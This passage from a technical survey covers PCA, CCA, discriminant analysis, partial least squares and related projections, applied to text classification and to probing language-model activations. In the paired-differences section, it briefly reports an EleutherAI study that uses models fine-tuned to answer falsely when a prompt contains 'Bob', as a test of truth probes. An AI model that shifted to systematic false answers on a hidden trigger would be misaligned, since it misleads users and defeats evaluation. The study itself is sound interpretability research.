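
Local latent semantic indexing runs a separate decomposition for each class. For each topic, Liu and colleagues ranked the training documents by their similarity to the topic's average document or to its 100 most predictive words, or with a support vector machine. They kept the top-ranked documents, five times as many as belonged to the topic, with a minimum of 350 and a maximum of 1,500 on the Reuters data. They then decomposed the matrix of these documents and trained a classifier for the topic on the resulting scores.

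The documents from outside the topic are essential. An early version by Hull used only documents on the topic, so the matrix contained no information about what distinguished them from other documents. The same problem arises with activations. In the two-coordinate example, centred PCA on one class gives (1, 0), the direction in which that class varies most. PCA on true statements alone describes how true statements differ from one another, which may have nothing to do with truth.

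Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the Reuters stories and on company web pages from 14 industry sectors. The table gives average F1, with a range where they tested several ways of ranking documents:

| inputs to the classifier | Reuters, all topics | Reuters, least common third | industry sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| all words | 81.5 | 71.1 | 80.6 |
| one decomposition, 250 directions | 73.3 | 50.7 | 64.0 |
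| local decompositions, 200 directions | 83.5–85.6 | 80.1 | 76.0–77.8 |

Local decompositions helped most with rare topics, which account for a larger share of the variance when only nearby documents are used. On the industry pages, where the classes were similar in size, local decompositions did better than a single decomposition but worse than the original words.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a weighted version. An initial support vector machine gives each document a relevance score r, and the researchers multiply the document's vector by

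1 / (1 + e^(−a(r + b))),

with a = 5 and b = 0.2. They then decompose the highest-scoring documents. With 10 directions on Reuters and 20 on the industry pages, average F1 was 7.4% and 10.2% higher, respectively, than with all words.

The researchers applied the same weighting to test documents, so these gains do not come from the projection alone. A document vector with a relevance score of −1 shrinks to about 2% of its length, while one with a score of +1 keeps almost all of it. The final classifier's input therefore already reflects the initial classifier's score. To test the directions themselves, a researcher could weight the training rows only for the decomposition, then compute all scores from unweighted activations.

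### PCA of class averages

A researcher can also replace all the inputs in a class with their average and decompose the averages. This removes the variation within classes from the matrix, apart from the sampling error of the averages. With q classes, the centred averages have rank at most q − 1, so 20 classes give at most 19 directions. With two classes, the only direction is the difference between the two averages.

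Sprinkling also approaches this result when the classes are equally common. As s becomes very large, the first q − 1 activation parts become the principal directions of the class averages. Both methods therefore share the weakness of ignoring how much the activations vary within a class along each direction. Measuring how well class-average subspaces retain the label requires training classifiers inside and outside them.

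### PCA of paired differences

The version commonly used on language models decomposes a matrix of activation differences between matched inputs. Each contrast pair is two texts that differ in one respect, such as a statement and its negation. Each row of the matrix is x⁺ − x⁻, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the pair's activations. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed using the top principal component of these rows as a truth direction. Fitting it requires no truth labels, although the researcher supplies the pairs and can use a few labels to choose the component's sign.

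EleutherAI, an AI research group, explains why this component can track truth. For two numbers A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

PCA on the differences therefore favours directions along which both members of the pair vary a lot and in opposite ways. A sentence's subject matter tends to shift both activations in the same direction, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. Truth shifts them in opposite directions, because exactly one member of the pair is true.

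Subtracting one member of a pair from the other can cancel much of the variation within classes. Suppose each pair in the two-coordinate example has one input from each class, and the positive member belongs to class +1 in half of the pairs. If the variation within classes is independent between the two members, the first component of the differences is (1, 0.24). If the variation in x₁ instead has a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, the first component is (1, 1.03). Projecting single inputs onto (1, 1.03) still classifies only 74% of them correctly, because a single input keeps the variation that subtraction removes. Comparing the scores of the two members identifies the one in class +1 in 98% of pairs. EleutherAI likewise found that its probes often needed the difference between the two scores to perform well.

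The order of subtraction affects what centring removes. If every row is the true member minus the false one, truth contributes the same vector to every row, and centring removes it. The researcher can avoid this by using the average difference itself, or by reversing the subtraction in a random half of the rows before PCA. If x⁺ always contains the affirmative statement, the contribution of truth varies from row to row, and centring usefully removes the constant effect of negation.

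Properties other than truth can also produce the top component. If exactly one answer in each pair agrees with an opinion quoted in the prompt, agreement shifts the two activations in opposite directions, just as truth does. PCA can't distinguish the two properties if they always coincide, and if they differ, it may select the one with the larger effect.

EleutherAI tried to improve the method by adding labels. One added term rewards variance between the average activations of true and false statements. Used alone, this term gives the mean-difference direction. Combined with an ordinary variance term, it gives a matrix of the same form as C + θccᵀ, so the approach is closely related to sprinkling. Other terms reward opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and similar scores for paraphrases.

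The group tested these combinations on 12 tasks with models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained "Bob" but to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". It fitted directions on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". The measure was the probability that a true statement scores above a false one, for which chance is 0.5. Averaged over all layers, PCA of paired differences scored 0.611, the mean difference 0.63 and the best combination 0.648. The 0.648 is the best of many settings on the same test, so it probably overstates the advantage. The term for opposite scores, which is the theoretical reason to expect the top component to track truth, lowered this average. The models had also not been fine-tuned on text at the token position where EleutherAI read the activations, which may have lowered all three scores.

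## Supervised projections: covariance, canonical correlation, class separation and regression

Sprinkling and PCA of class averages both lead towards the mean-difference direction, which ignores how much the activations vary within each class. Whitening the activations corrects for this variation. The standard supervised projections all start from the same matrix and differ mainly in whether they whiten the activations, the labels, both or neither.

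That matrix is the cross-covariance

C_XY = XᵀY / n,

which has d rows and q columns. Each entry is the covariance between one activation coordinate and one label column. C is still the covariance matrix of the activations, and C_Y = YᵀY / n is the covariance matrix of the labels.

| method | matrix to decompose | what is whitened |
|---|---|---|
| cross-covariance decomposition | C_XY | neither side |
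| reduced-rank regression | C^(−1/2)C_XY | activations |
| canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | C^(−1/2)C_XY C_Y^(−1/2) | activations and labels |
| linear discriminant analysis | the CCA matrix, with class labels | activations and labels |

*Generalized eigen, singular value, and partial least squares decompositions* (Beaton, 2020) uses one software function for the methods in the top three rows of this table. The user supplies no inverse covariance matrices for the cross-covariance decomposition, one for reduced-rank regression and two for CCA.

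### What each method ranks highest

Let a be a direction in the activations and b a weighted combination of labels. The covariance between the scores Xa and Yb is

aᵀC_XY b = correlation × standard deviation of Xa × standard deviation of Yb.

The cross-covariance decomposition finds unit vectors a and b that maximise the covariance of Xa and Yb, which is the product of their correlation and their two standard deviations. Whitening the activations removes the standard deviation of Xa from this product, and whitening the labels removes the standard deviation of Yb.

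Suppose that there are three activation coordinates and three labels, and that each coordinate correlates only with its own label. The coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, and so are the labels. The squared singular values are then:

| coordinate and label | R² | label variance | coordinate variance | cross-covariance | reduced-rank regression | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
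| B | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With k = 1, the cross-covariance decomposition keeps coordinate C, which predicts its label poorly but varies a great deal. Reduced-rank regression keeps B, which explains the most label variance in absolute terms. CCA keeps A, which has the highest correlation with its label.

### Cross-covariance decomposition

The objective is to maximise aᵀC_XY b over unit vectors a and b, with each further direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. The singular value decomposition of C_XY solves this problem, and the left singular vectors are the activation directions.

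1. Centre X and Y, and standardise their columns if differences in scale are not meaningful.
2. Compute C_XY = XᵀY / n.
3. Take the k leading left singular vectors as the columns of A.
4. Compute the scores XA and train a classifier or regression on them.

The method doesn't require inverting a matrix, so it also works when there are fewer inputs than coordinates. It gives at most q directions. With one label, the only direction is c, the column of covariances from the discussion of sprinkling.

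In the two-coordinate example, both coordinates have a covariance of 1 with the label, so c = (1, 1) weights them equally, although x₁ alone explains 10% of label variance and x₂ alone explains 50%. Standardising the columns changes the weights on the original coordinates to (1, 5) and raises accuracy from 74% to 84.8%, compared with 85.4% for the best possible linear direction. Standardising comes this close because the variation within classes is uncorrelated between the two coordinates. If the coordinates shared noise, only full whitening could remove it.

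Scaling also affects how much the methods differ from one another. Beaton related six timed cognitive tests to age and two brain volumes in 138 synthetic patient records. The cross-covariance decomposition, reduced-rank regression and CCA gave the patients very similar scores when the columns were standardised, but the scores differed much more when the columns were only centred.

The cross-covariance decomposition is the core of partial least squares, a family of methods for regression with many correlated inputs. To find more directions than there are labels, partial least squares regression subtracts from X everything the current score can predict, then computes the cross-covariance again. In the two-coordinate example, the first direction is (1, 1) and the next is (−1, 1). A regression on both scores is equivalent to one on both coordinates, so adding the second direction raises accuracy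 from 74% to 85%.

*Partial least squares discriminant analysis* derives the same pattern for any two classes of equal size. With one component, the method classifies inputs by their distance to the class averages, and with all components it is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis. The paper concludes that the method has no significant advantage over these older methods for classification and calls it "an algorithm full of dangers", although its weights can help explain what separates the classes.

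Ritchie, Balzano and colleagues (2020) observe in *Supervised PCA* that partial least squares tends to favour directions with high variance over directions with high correlation, and so behaves much like regression on principal components. Unlike PCA, however, it uses the labels. *Partial least squares discrimination with heterogeneous covariance structures* cites a proof by Liu and Rayens that, for two groups, partial least squares misclassifies fewer inputs than PCA. With a single component in the two-coordinate example, partial least squares is also more accurate, at 74% against 65% for PCA.

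With class labels, the cross-covariance depends strongly on class size. Let π_g be the share of inputs in class g, and m_g the class average minus the overall average. Column g of C_XY equals π_g m_g, so

C_XY C_XYᵀ = Σ π_g² m_g m_gᵀ.

If one class is ten times rarer than another and equally far from the overall average, it therefore contributes a hundredth as much. Whitening only the labels replaces π_g² with π_g. The result is the between-class covariance matrix

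C_between = Σ π_g m_g m_gᵀ,

whose eigenvectors are the principal directions of the class averages, with each average weighted by the size of its class. The same matrix is central to discriminant analysis. In *Partial least squares for discrimination*, Barker and Rayens asked why a method designed for regression can find group structure, and traced the answer through its relationship with CCA and discriminant analysis.

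### Canonical correlation analysis

Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936 to find the most strongly correlated projections of two data sets. The objective, in the form given by *Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis for Multi-view Structured Data* (2019), is to maximise aᵀC_XY b subject to

aᵀCa = 1 and bᵀC_Y b = 1.

Both scores then have unit variance, so their covariance is their correlation. Eliminating b gives

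C_XY C_Y⁻¹ C_XYᵀ a = ρ²Ca,

where ρ is the canonical correlation. An equivalent solution uses the decomposition of the whitened matrix:

1. Centre X and Y.
2. Add a small multiple of the identity to C, giving C + γI. With class labels, drop one column of Y, because the centred 0/1 columns sum to zero and C_Y would have no inverse.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of (C + γI)^(−1/2) C_XY C_Y^(−1/2).
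4. Multiply the k leading left singular vectors by (C + γI)^(−1/2) to obtain A, and compute the scores XA.
5. Recompute the correlations on held-out inputs.

Without the γI term, the scores on the training inputs are exactly uncorrelated and the singular values are the canonical correlations. As with sprinkling, an orthogonal projection requires first orthonormalising the columns of A.

*Multiset Canonical Correlation Analysis simply explained* (2018) describes how to compute CCA another way, by whitening each data set with PCA, putting the results side by side and applying PCA again. For two data sets, the covariance matrix in the second PCA has identity matrices as its diagonal blocks and the whitened cross-covariance in its off-diagonal blocks. Each canonical correlation ρ produces two eigenvalues, 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so the leading components correspond to the most strongly correlated pairs.

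Canonical correlations are unchanged by any invertible linear change of coordinates on either side, such as expressing latitude in radians rather than degrees or standardising the activations. But CCA also does not favour directions with large variance over those with tiny variance. When there are fewer inputs than coordinates, some direction usually correlates perfectly with any training label, which is why step 2 includes γ.

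### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis applies only to class labels. It looks for directions along which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread inside the classes. The objective is to maximise

aᵀC_between a / aᵀC_within a,

where C_within is the average covariance inside the classes and C = C_within + C_between. The solutions are the eigenvectors of

C_between a = λC_within a.

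*One-shot Distributed Algorithm for Generalized Eigenvalue Problem* (2020) lists this equation, CCA and partial least squares as instances of a single problem, Aw = λBw, which standard numerical software can solve. A short procedure also shows how discriminant analysis relates to PCA of class averages:

1. Compute the class averages and subtract the overall average from each.
2. Subtract from every training activation the average of its class, and compute C_within from the remainders. Add γI if there are few inputs.
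3. Multiply the centred class averages by C_within^(−1/2).
4. Apply PCA to the results, weighting each by the size of its class, and keep k directions.
5. Multiply these directions by C_within^(−1/2) to obtain A.

Discriminant analysis is PCA of the class averages in coordinates where the spread within classes is equal in every direction. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the full set of discriminant directions retains everything in the activations that helps identify the class. If the covariance matrices differ, a curved boundary can separate the classes better than a flat one, and the classes may also differ along directions that discriminant analysis ignores.

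CCA with 0/1 class columns gives the same directions. For such columns, and using a pseudo-inverse for C_Y,

C_XY C_Y⁻¹ C_XYᵀ = C_between,

so the CCA equation becomes C_between a = ρ²Ca. Substituting C = C_within + C_between and rearranging gives

C_between a = [ρ² / (1 − ρ²)] C_within a.

This is the equation of discriminant analysis with λ = ρ²/(1 − ρ²). Since λ increases with ρ, both methods also rank the directions in the same order.

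As with PCA of class averages, there are at most q − 1 directions, because the weighted averages π_g m_g sum to zero. A true/false label gives only one direction, even if true and false statements differ in several ways. Splitting each class by a second property, such as whether the statement contains a negation, gives four classes and up to three directions.

Ritchie and colleagues cite earlier results in which PCA was better than discriminant analysis as preparation for a classifier, especially with few training samples. Discriminant analysis inverts C_within, which has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, about 8.4 million for d = 4096, and errors in its smallest eigenvalues have a large effect on the inverse.

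### Reduced-rank regression

Ordinary regression fits each label column separately. Reduced-rank regression requires all q predictions to depend on the same k scores. It minimises

‖Y − XAB‖²,

where A has d rows and k columns, and B has k rows and q columns.

1. Fit the full regression, with coefficients F = (C + γI)⁻¹C_XY.
2. Compute the q × q matrix C_XYᵀF. If γ = 0, this is the covariance matrix of the predicted labels XF.
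3. Take its k leading eigenvectors as the columns of V.
4. Set A = FV and B = Vᵀ.

With γ = 0, this amounts to PCA of the predictions. The method finds the k combinations of labels that account for most of the predictable label variance, then keeps the activation scores that predict them. It is most useful with many related labels, such as hundreds of ratings of the same words. With two labels, such as latitude and longitude, k = 2 gives the ordinary regression. With k = 1, the result depends on the labels' units, because a label with a larger variance contributes more to the squared error.

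Several other projections are special cases of reduced-rank regression. If the labels are the activations (Y = X), the predictions equal X, so the method becomes PCA. If the researcher whitens the labels beforehand, it becomes CCA. *A Least-Squares Unified View of PCA, LDA, CCA and Spectral Graph Methods* (2008) extends this to a large family of methods, each a weighted version of reduced-rank regression.

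For class labels, whitening usually makes sense. Without it, reduced-rank regression gives rare classes little weight, for the same reason as the cross-covariance decomposition.

### Keeping every direction

The label weighting determines which directions come first. If k is large enough to keep every direction with a non-zero singular value, the weighting no longer affects the subspace, and the methods give only two different subspaces. The cross-covariance decomposition gives the subspace spanned by the columns of C_XY. Reduced-rank regression, CCA and discriminant analysis all give the one spanned by the columns of C⁻¹C_XY. For class labels, the first is spanned by the differences between class averages, and the second by those differences multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix.

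Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared the two subspaces on a text model, BERT, and a speech model, HuBERT. They estimated each subspace on one set of data, trained a linear classifier inside it on another and measured accuracy on a third:

| label | classes | most common class | random subspace | cross-covariance | discriminant analysis | all activations |
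|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender (BERT) | 2 | 53.5% | 60.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| profession (BERT) | 28 | 30.0% | 53.4% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| speech sound (HuBERT) | 39 | 7.8% | 57.9% | 76.6% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| speaker (HuBERT) | 40 | 2.7% | 7.5% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 79.9% |

PCA of class averages came within 0.2 percentage points of the cross-covariance figure for every label, as expected, since the two methods find almost the same subspace.

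Whitening made no practical difference for gender, but a large one for speakers. A classifier trained in the speaker subspace from the cross-covariance identified the speech sound 60.6% of the time, compared with 11.7% in the subspace from discriminant analysis. Activations along the directions in which average speakers differ evidently also vary with the sound being spoken, and whitening reduces the weight of that variation. Even with whitening, accuracy at identifying speakers was far below the 79.9% for all activations. The subspace was estimated from different speakers than those used for the classifier, so part of the loss reflects a failure to generalise to new voices.

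### Two classes

With two classes, one label column is enough, so C_Y is a single number and whitening the labels doesn't change the direction. The four methods therefore give only two directions, the mean difference for the cross-covariance decomposition and the mean difference multiplied by C⁻¹ for the other three. Replacing C⁻¹ with C_within⁻¹ changes only the vector's length.

In the two-coordinate example, the covariance matrix has 10 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and its determinant is 19. Multiplying c = (1, 1) by the inverse gives

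C⁻¹c = (2 − 1, −1 + 10) / 19 = (1, 9) / 19.

For any direction a, the label fit is R² = (aᵀc)² / aᵀCa, because the label has variance 1. This is 4/14 for (1, 1) and 100/190 for (1, 9). The accuracy is Φ(aᵀμ / √(aᵀC_within a)), which is Φ(2/√10) for (1, 1) and Φ(10/√90) for (1, 9).

| | direction | variance captured | R² | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean difference | (1, 1) | 58% | 0.29 | 74% |
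| mean difference times inverse covariance | (1, 9) | 19% | 0.53 | 85% |

The direction (1, 9) weights x₂ more heavily because the classes overlap less there. It gives x₁ a small weight because x₁ provides some independent evidence about the class. This direction predicts the label much better than (1, 1), but captures a third as much variance.

Adding γI before inverting gives a compromise between the two. In the example, the direction becomes (1 + γ, 9 + γ). The accuracy is 84% with γ = 2, where the direction is (3, 11), and 79% with γ = 8, where it is (9, 17). As γ grows further, the direction approaches (1, 1). There is no reason to add γI when the covariances are exact, but when they are estimated from few inputs, a moderate γ often improves held-out accuracy because it limits the influence of directions whose variance is poorly estimated.

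Researchers use both directions on current language models. Marks and Tegmark used the mean difference as a truth direction and called the method mass-mean probing. Naowarat and colleagues' list of applications of discriminant analysis includes a 2022 study of how a multilingual model represents language and token position, and a 2025 study that estimated directions for changing the predictions of Gemma and LLaMA-3.

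### Readout weights and pattern

The directions (1, 1) and (1, 9) can describe the same effect of the label. (1, 1) is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the label changes, and (1, 9) is a set of readout weights, used to extract the label from an activation. Neuroscientists encountered this distinction when they trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity and tried to infer from the weights where the activity came from.

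*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One measures a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other measures only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The heartbeat sensor has a large weight although it measures no brain signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

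A sensor can also get a weight of zero even though its reading changes with the signal. This happens if a third sensor repeats the first one's reading with extra noise, because it adds nothing to the prediction.

To obtain the pattern from the weights, let A hold the readout weights for k scores, and write the activations as a part that follows the scores Z = XA plus a remainder:

X = ZPᵀ + E.

Haufe and colleagues proved that exactly one matrix P leaves a remainder E that is uncorrelated with the scores:

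P = CA(AᵀCA)⁻¹.

The same matrix comes from a regression of the activations on the scores. For a single score, P is proportional to Ca, so a researcher only has to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. In the two-coordinate example,

C(1, 9) = (10 + 9, 1 + 18) = (19, 19),

which points along (1, 1). The agreement is not a coincidence. Least-squares weights have the form a = C⁻¹c, so multiplying them by C always returns c, the covariance of each coordinate with the label. For two classes, c points along the mean difference. The cross-covariance decomposition and discriminant analysis therefore disagree about how to read the label, but agree about how the activations move with it.

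In a stronger example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ on average only in the first coordinate. The noise in the two coordinates has a strong negative correlation. Discriminant analysis gives the weights (1, 2). The second coordinate gets twice the weight because adding it cancels noise in the first. This raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 for the first coordinate alone to 0.92. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix returns (1, 0), the direction in which the class averages differ.

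The formula gives the pattern of a score, which can differ from the pattern of the label. If a researcher uses (1, 1) as readout weights in the two-coordinate example, the formula gives C(1, 1) = (11, 3), because the score x₁ + x₂ contains much of the noise in x₁. A probe with a strong penalty on its weights can have the same problem. Computing the activations' covariance with the label directly avoids this problem. With either method, the pattern includes the effects of other properties that correlate with the label. For example, if true statements in the data set are longer on average, part of the pattern reflects length.

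Weights and pattern are parallel only if the weights lie along a principal direction, because only then is Ca a multiple of a. This is always true for PCA components and for whitened activations. For CCA, *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* recommends converting the coefficients to patterns before interpreting them. This conversion is now routine in neuroscience. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it with a standard software package before comparing brain regions.

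Coordinates in a language model have no location to identify, but the distinction between weights and patterns still matters when comparing directions. The cosine between (1, 9) and (1, 1) is 0.78, and between Haufe's (1, 2) and (1, 0) it is 0.45. With thousands of correlated coordinates, the cosine can be close to zero. A small cosine between a probe's weights and a mean difference is therefore not evidence that the model has two separate representations of the label. Comparing two patterns is more informative.

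The choice also matters for editing activations. Adding twice the pattern (1, 1) to the class −1 average, (−1, −1), gives the class +1 average, (1, 1). Moving the class −1 average along the weights (1, 9) until its score matches that of the class +1 average gives (−0.76, 1.20), with x₁ almost unchanged. Feucht suggests that the mean difference worked well for Marks and Tegmark partly because it focuses on class averages.

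### CCA between two sets of activations

The second matrix in CCA can hold activations from another layer, model or stage of training for the same inputs, instead of labels. The canonical correlations then measure how similar the two sets of activations are. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this use in *SVCCA* (2017). They reduced each matrix with PCA to the directions that hold 99% of its variance, applied CCA and averaged the correlations.

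A plain average of the canonical correlations gives equal weight to every canonical pair, including pairs that account for little of the activations. In *Insights on Representational Similarity in Neural Networks with Canonical Correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) therefore proposed projection-weighted CCA, which weights each correlation by the sum of the absolute inner products between its scores and the activation columns. The result can depend on which of the two matrices supplies the weights.

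Researchers soon applied both versions to language models. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Language Models with SVCCA* (2019), Saphra and Lopez compared a language model during training with networks trained to label parts of speech or topics. The language model acquired information about parts of speech early, while its information about topic continued to develop. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) used projection-weighted CCA to compare the layers of transformers trained for translation and for language modelling.

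A high correlation between two sets of activations does not show what they have in common. *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (2018) shows that canonical directions match the discriminant directions when only class membership connects two data sets, and considers separately the case where other factors connect them. Two layers of one model share much information about the text, so their canonical directions need not correspond to any particular label.

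Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Any measure unchanged by every invertible linear map depends only on the space spanned by the columns of each activation matrix. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the columns of a centred matrix usually span every centred vector of values over the inputs, so all canonical correlations are 1, even between a trained model and a random one. Correlations stay inflated with somewhat larger samples. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian activations with d coordinates and n inputs, the average squared canonical correlation is about d/(n − 1), or 0.41 with 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 inputs.

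Reducing the activations to 50 directions with PCA lowers this baseline to 0.05 for 1,000 inputs. But the result then depends on how the number of directions is chosen. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction holds about 99.9% of the variance, so a rule that keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance would keep only that one.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For centred activation matrices X and X′, its linear form is

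‖XᵀX′‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖X′ᵀX′‖).

The numerator of linear CKA is proportional to the sum of squared singular values of the cross-covariance, so the measure whitens neither set of activations. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set leaves it unchanged, but other linear maps change it. In tests on networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, linear CKA matched corresponding layers far more reliably than the CCA measures.

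Feucht's January 2026 notes on activation covariance mention CKA as another use of covariance matrices. CKA has its own weaknesses. In layers where one direction has very high variance, such as the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, it depends almost entirely on that direction. It can also be high for unrelated activations when there are few inputs. If two unrelated sets of activations have the same variances λᵢ, their expected CKA on n inputs is about m/(n + m), where m = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.80 if variance is equal in all 4,096 directions, and 0.05 if variance is concentrated enough that m = 50. Shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing the measure gives the appropriate baseline for either method.

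## Trading reconstruction against label fit

PCA chooses directions that reconstruct the activations, while reduced-rank regression chooses directions that predict the labels. In the two-coordinate example, PCA's direction, (1, 0.12), predicts the labels poorly, and the regression's direction, (1, 9), reconstructs the activations poorly. Principal covariates regression, which De Jong and Kiers introduced in 1992, minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction and prediction errors. Several later methods combine the same two aims in other ways.

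### Principal covariates regression

The method looks for k scores XA that minimise

α ‖X − XAP‖² / ‖X‖² + (1 − α) ‖Y − XAB‖² / ‖Y‖².

The matrix P rebuilds the activations from the scores, and B predicts the labels from the same scores. The researcher chooses α between 0 and 1. The method is PCA when α = 1 and reduced-rank regression when α = 0. P is a free decoder, so its writing directions may differ from the reading directions in A, as in an oblique projection.

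Dividing each error by its total puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this step, multiplying every activation by 10 would multiply the reconstruction error by 100 and change the meaning of α. The raw errors also grow with the number of columns. With 4,096 standardised coordinates and one standardised label, ‖X‖² is 4,096 times ‖Y‖², so equal weights on the raw errors would give nearly the same result as PCA.

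Helfrecht, Cersonsky and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression*, give a solution that closely follows the original derivation. Only the space spanned by the scores affects the loss, so one can choose scores T = XA with TᵀT = I. The best decoders are then P = TᵀX and B = TᵀY, and minimising the loss is the same as maximising tr(TᵀGT), where

G = α XXᵀ / ‖X‖² + (1 − α) ŶŶᵀ / ‖Y‖².

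The best T consists of the k leading eigenvectors of G. Sprinkling uses the same mixture, but with the raw labels Y instead of Ŷ, the labels predicted by a regression on the activations.

The fitted labels are necessary because the scores must be linear functions of the activations, as in Yu and colleagues' method. The raw labels Y usually contain a part that no linear function of the activations predicts, and the eigenvectors of a matrix built from Y could include some of it. This part is uncorrelated with every possible score, so removing it does not change which scores are best.

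With fewer inputs than coordinates, however, Ŷ usually equals Y on the training rows, and the replacement achieves nothing. The regression therefore needs a penalty, as in this procedure:

1. Centre X and Y, and standardise their columns if needed.
2. Compute F = (C + γI)⁻¹C_XY and the fitted labels Ŷ = XF, choosing γ on validation data.
3. Join the matrices √α X/‖X‖ and √(1 − α) Ŷ/‖Y‖ side by side, and compute the k largest singular values Sₖ and the matching right singular vectors Vₖ.
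4. Set A = MVₖSₖ⁻¹, where M consists of √α I/‖X‖ and √(1 − α) F/‖Y‖ side by side.
5. Compute the scores XA for training and held-out inputs, and fit the final regression or classifier on the training scores.
6. Repeat for several values of α and k, and choose among them on validation data.

There is an equivalent solution with a d × d matrix, which is convenient when n is much larger than d. Without a penalty, its directions are a = C^(−1/2)u, where u is a leading eigenvector of

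α C / tr(C) + (1 − α) C^(−1/2)C_XY C_XYᵀC^(−1/2) / tr(C_Y).

The first term is the matrix that PCA decomposes. The second is the whitened cross-covariance of reduced-rank regression, multiplied by its own transpose.

### The two-coordinate example

With one score, the trade-off looks like this:

| α | reading direction | writing direction | variance captured | R² | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
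| 1 | (1, 0.12) | (1, 0.12) | 84% | 0.12 | 65% |
| 0.5 | (1, 1.31) | (1, 0.32) | 73% | 0.33 | 76% |
| 0.25 | (1, 4.02) | (1, 0.65) | 46% | 0.50 | 84% |
| 0 | (1, 9) | (1, 1) | 32% | 0.53 | 85% |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces explained variance by 11 percentage points and nearly triples R². Lowering it from 0.25 to 0 reduces explained variance by another 14 points and raises R² by only 0.03. Intermediate values of α therefore suit a researcher who cares about both quantities. Sprinkling with equal total weight on activations and labels, which corresponds to α = 0.5, reached an accuracy of only 68%.

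As α falls, the reading direction moves towards the best readout weights and the writing direction moves towards the mean difference. The variance figures depend on allowing these directions to differ. If reading and writing use the same unit vector, (1, 9) captures 19% of the variance instead of 32%.

### When the conflict is mild

The conflict is severe in this example because there is room for only one direction. Suppose instead that a researcher keeps the first k − q principal components and adds q label directions, such as the columns of C⁻¹C_XY. A regression on the resulting scores fits the labels as well as a regression on all the coordinates. The new subspace still contains the first k − q components, so it captures a variance of at least λ₁ + … + λₖ₋q. PCA with k components captures λ₁ + … + λₖ. The exchange therefore costs at most

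λₖ₋q₊₁ + … + λₖ,

the variance of the q components that the label directions replace.

These are the smallest of the k variances, so the loss is at most q/k of the variance PCA captures. With one label and 20 directions, the bound is 5%, and the actual loss is usually much smaller because the variances fall quickly. With k = q = 1, the bound is useless because it allows a loss of 100%.

Principal covariates regression with a very small positive α makes nearly the same trade-off. The first q scores fit the labels, and the others capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. When α is exactly 0, the objective no longer favors useful directions for the other scores. Helfrecht and colleagues fitted two scores to data on atoms in organic crystals, with a magnetic property of each nucleus as the label. At α = 0, the first score predicted the property, but the second carried no meaningful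 information. At α = 1, the two scores clearly separated the chemical elements.

In *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest a low but non-zero α, such as 0.05, for studying how a classifier separates two classes. They replace the class labels with a trained linear classifier's scores for each class, scaled to about the same variance as X. For language-model activations, these scores could be the outputs of a linear probe. On molecules labelled as toxic or non-toxic, a classifier trained on PCA projections predicted that every molecule was non-toxic, the more common class. Predictions improved as α fell, and eventually became better than those of a classifier trained on all the original features.

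### Related methods

Other methods replace the free decoder, the measure of label fit or the sum itself:

| method | objective | solution | limit with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| principal covariates regression | two errors, free decoder | one decomposition | reduced-rank regression |
| multiobjective supervised PCA | two errors, same directions for reading and writing | gradient search | reduced-rank regression |
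| covariance-supervised PCA | squared covariance with the labels plus variance | one decomposition | cross-covariance decomposition |
| continuum regression | label fit times a power of variance | one direction at a time | ordinary regression |
| nuclear-norm version | two errors plus a penalty on singular values | one decomposition, then shrinkage | penalised reduced-rank regression |

Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, multiplies the two aims instead of adding them. For one label, it finds the unit vector a that maximises

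R² × (aᵀCa)^τ.

This is ordinary regression at τ = 0 and partial least squares at τ = 1, and it approaches PCA as τ grows. In the two-coordinate example, the first direction moves from (1, 9) through (1, 1) to (1, 0.12) as τ increases. For τ between 0 and 1, the first direction has the form (C + γI)⁻¹c, which is also the direction given by regression with a penalty on the weights.

The multiobjective method of Ritchie and colleagues minimises a prediction loss plus λ‖X − XAAᵀ‖², where A has perpendicular unit columns. The result is always an orthogonal projection. The prediction loss can be the logistic loss, which suits class labels better than squared error. There is no formula for the solution, so their algorithm starts from the principal components and searches over subspaces by gradient steps.

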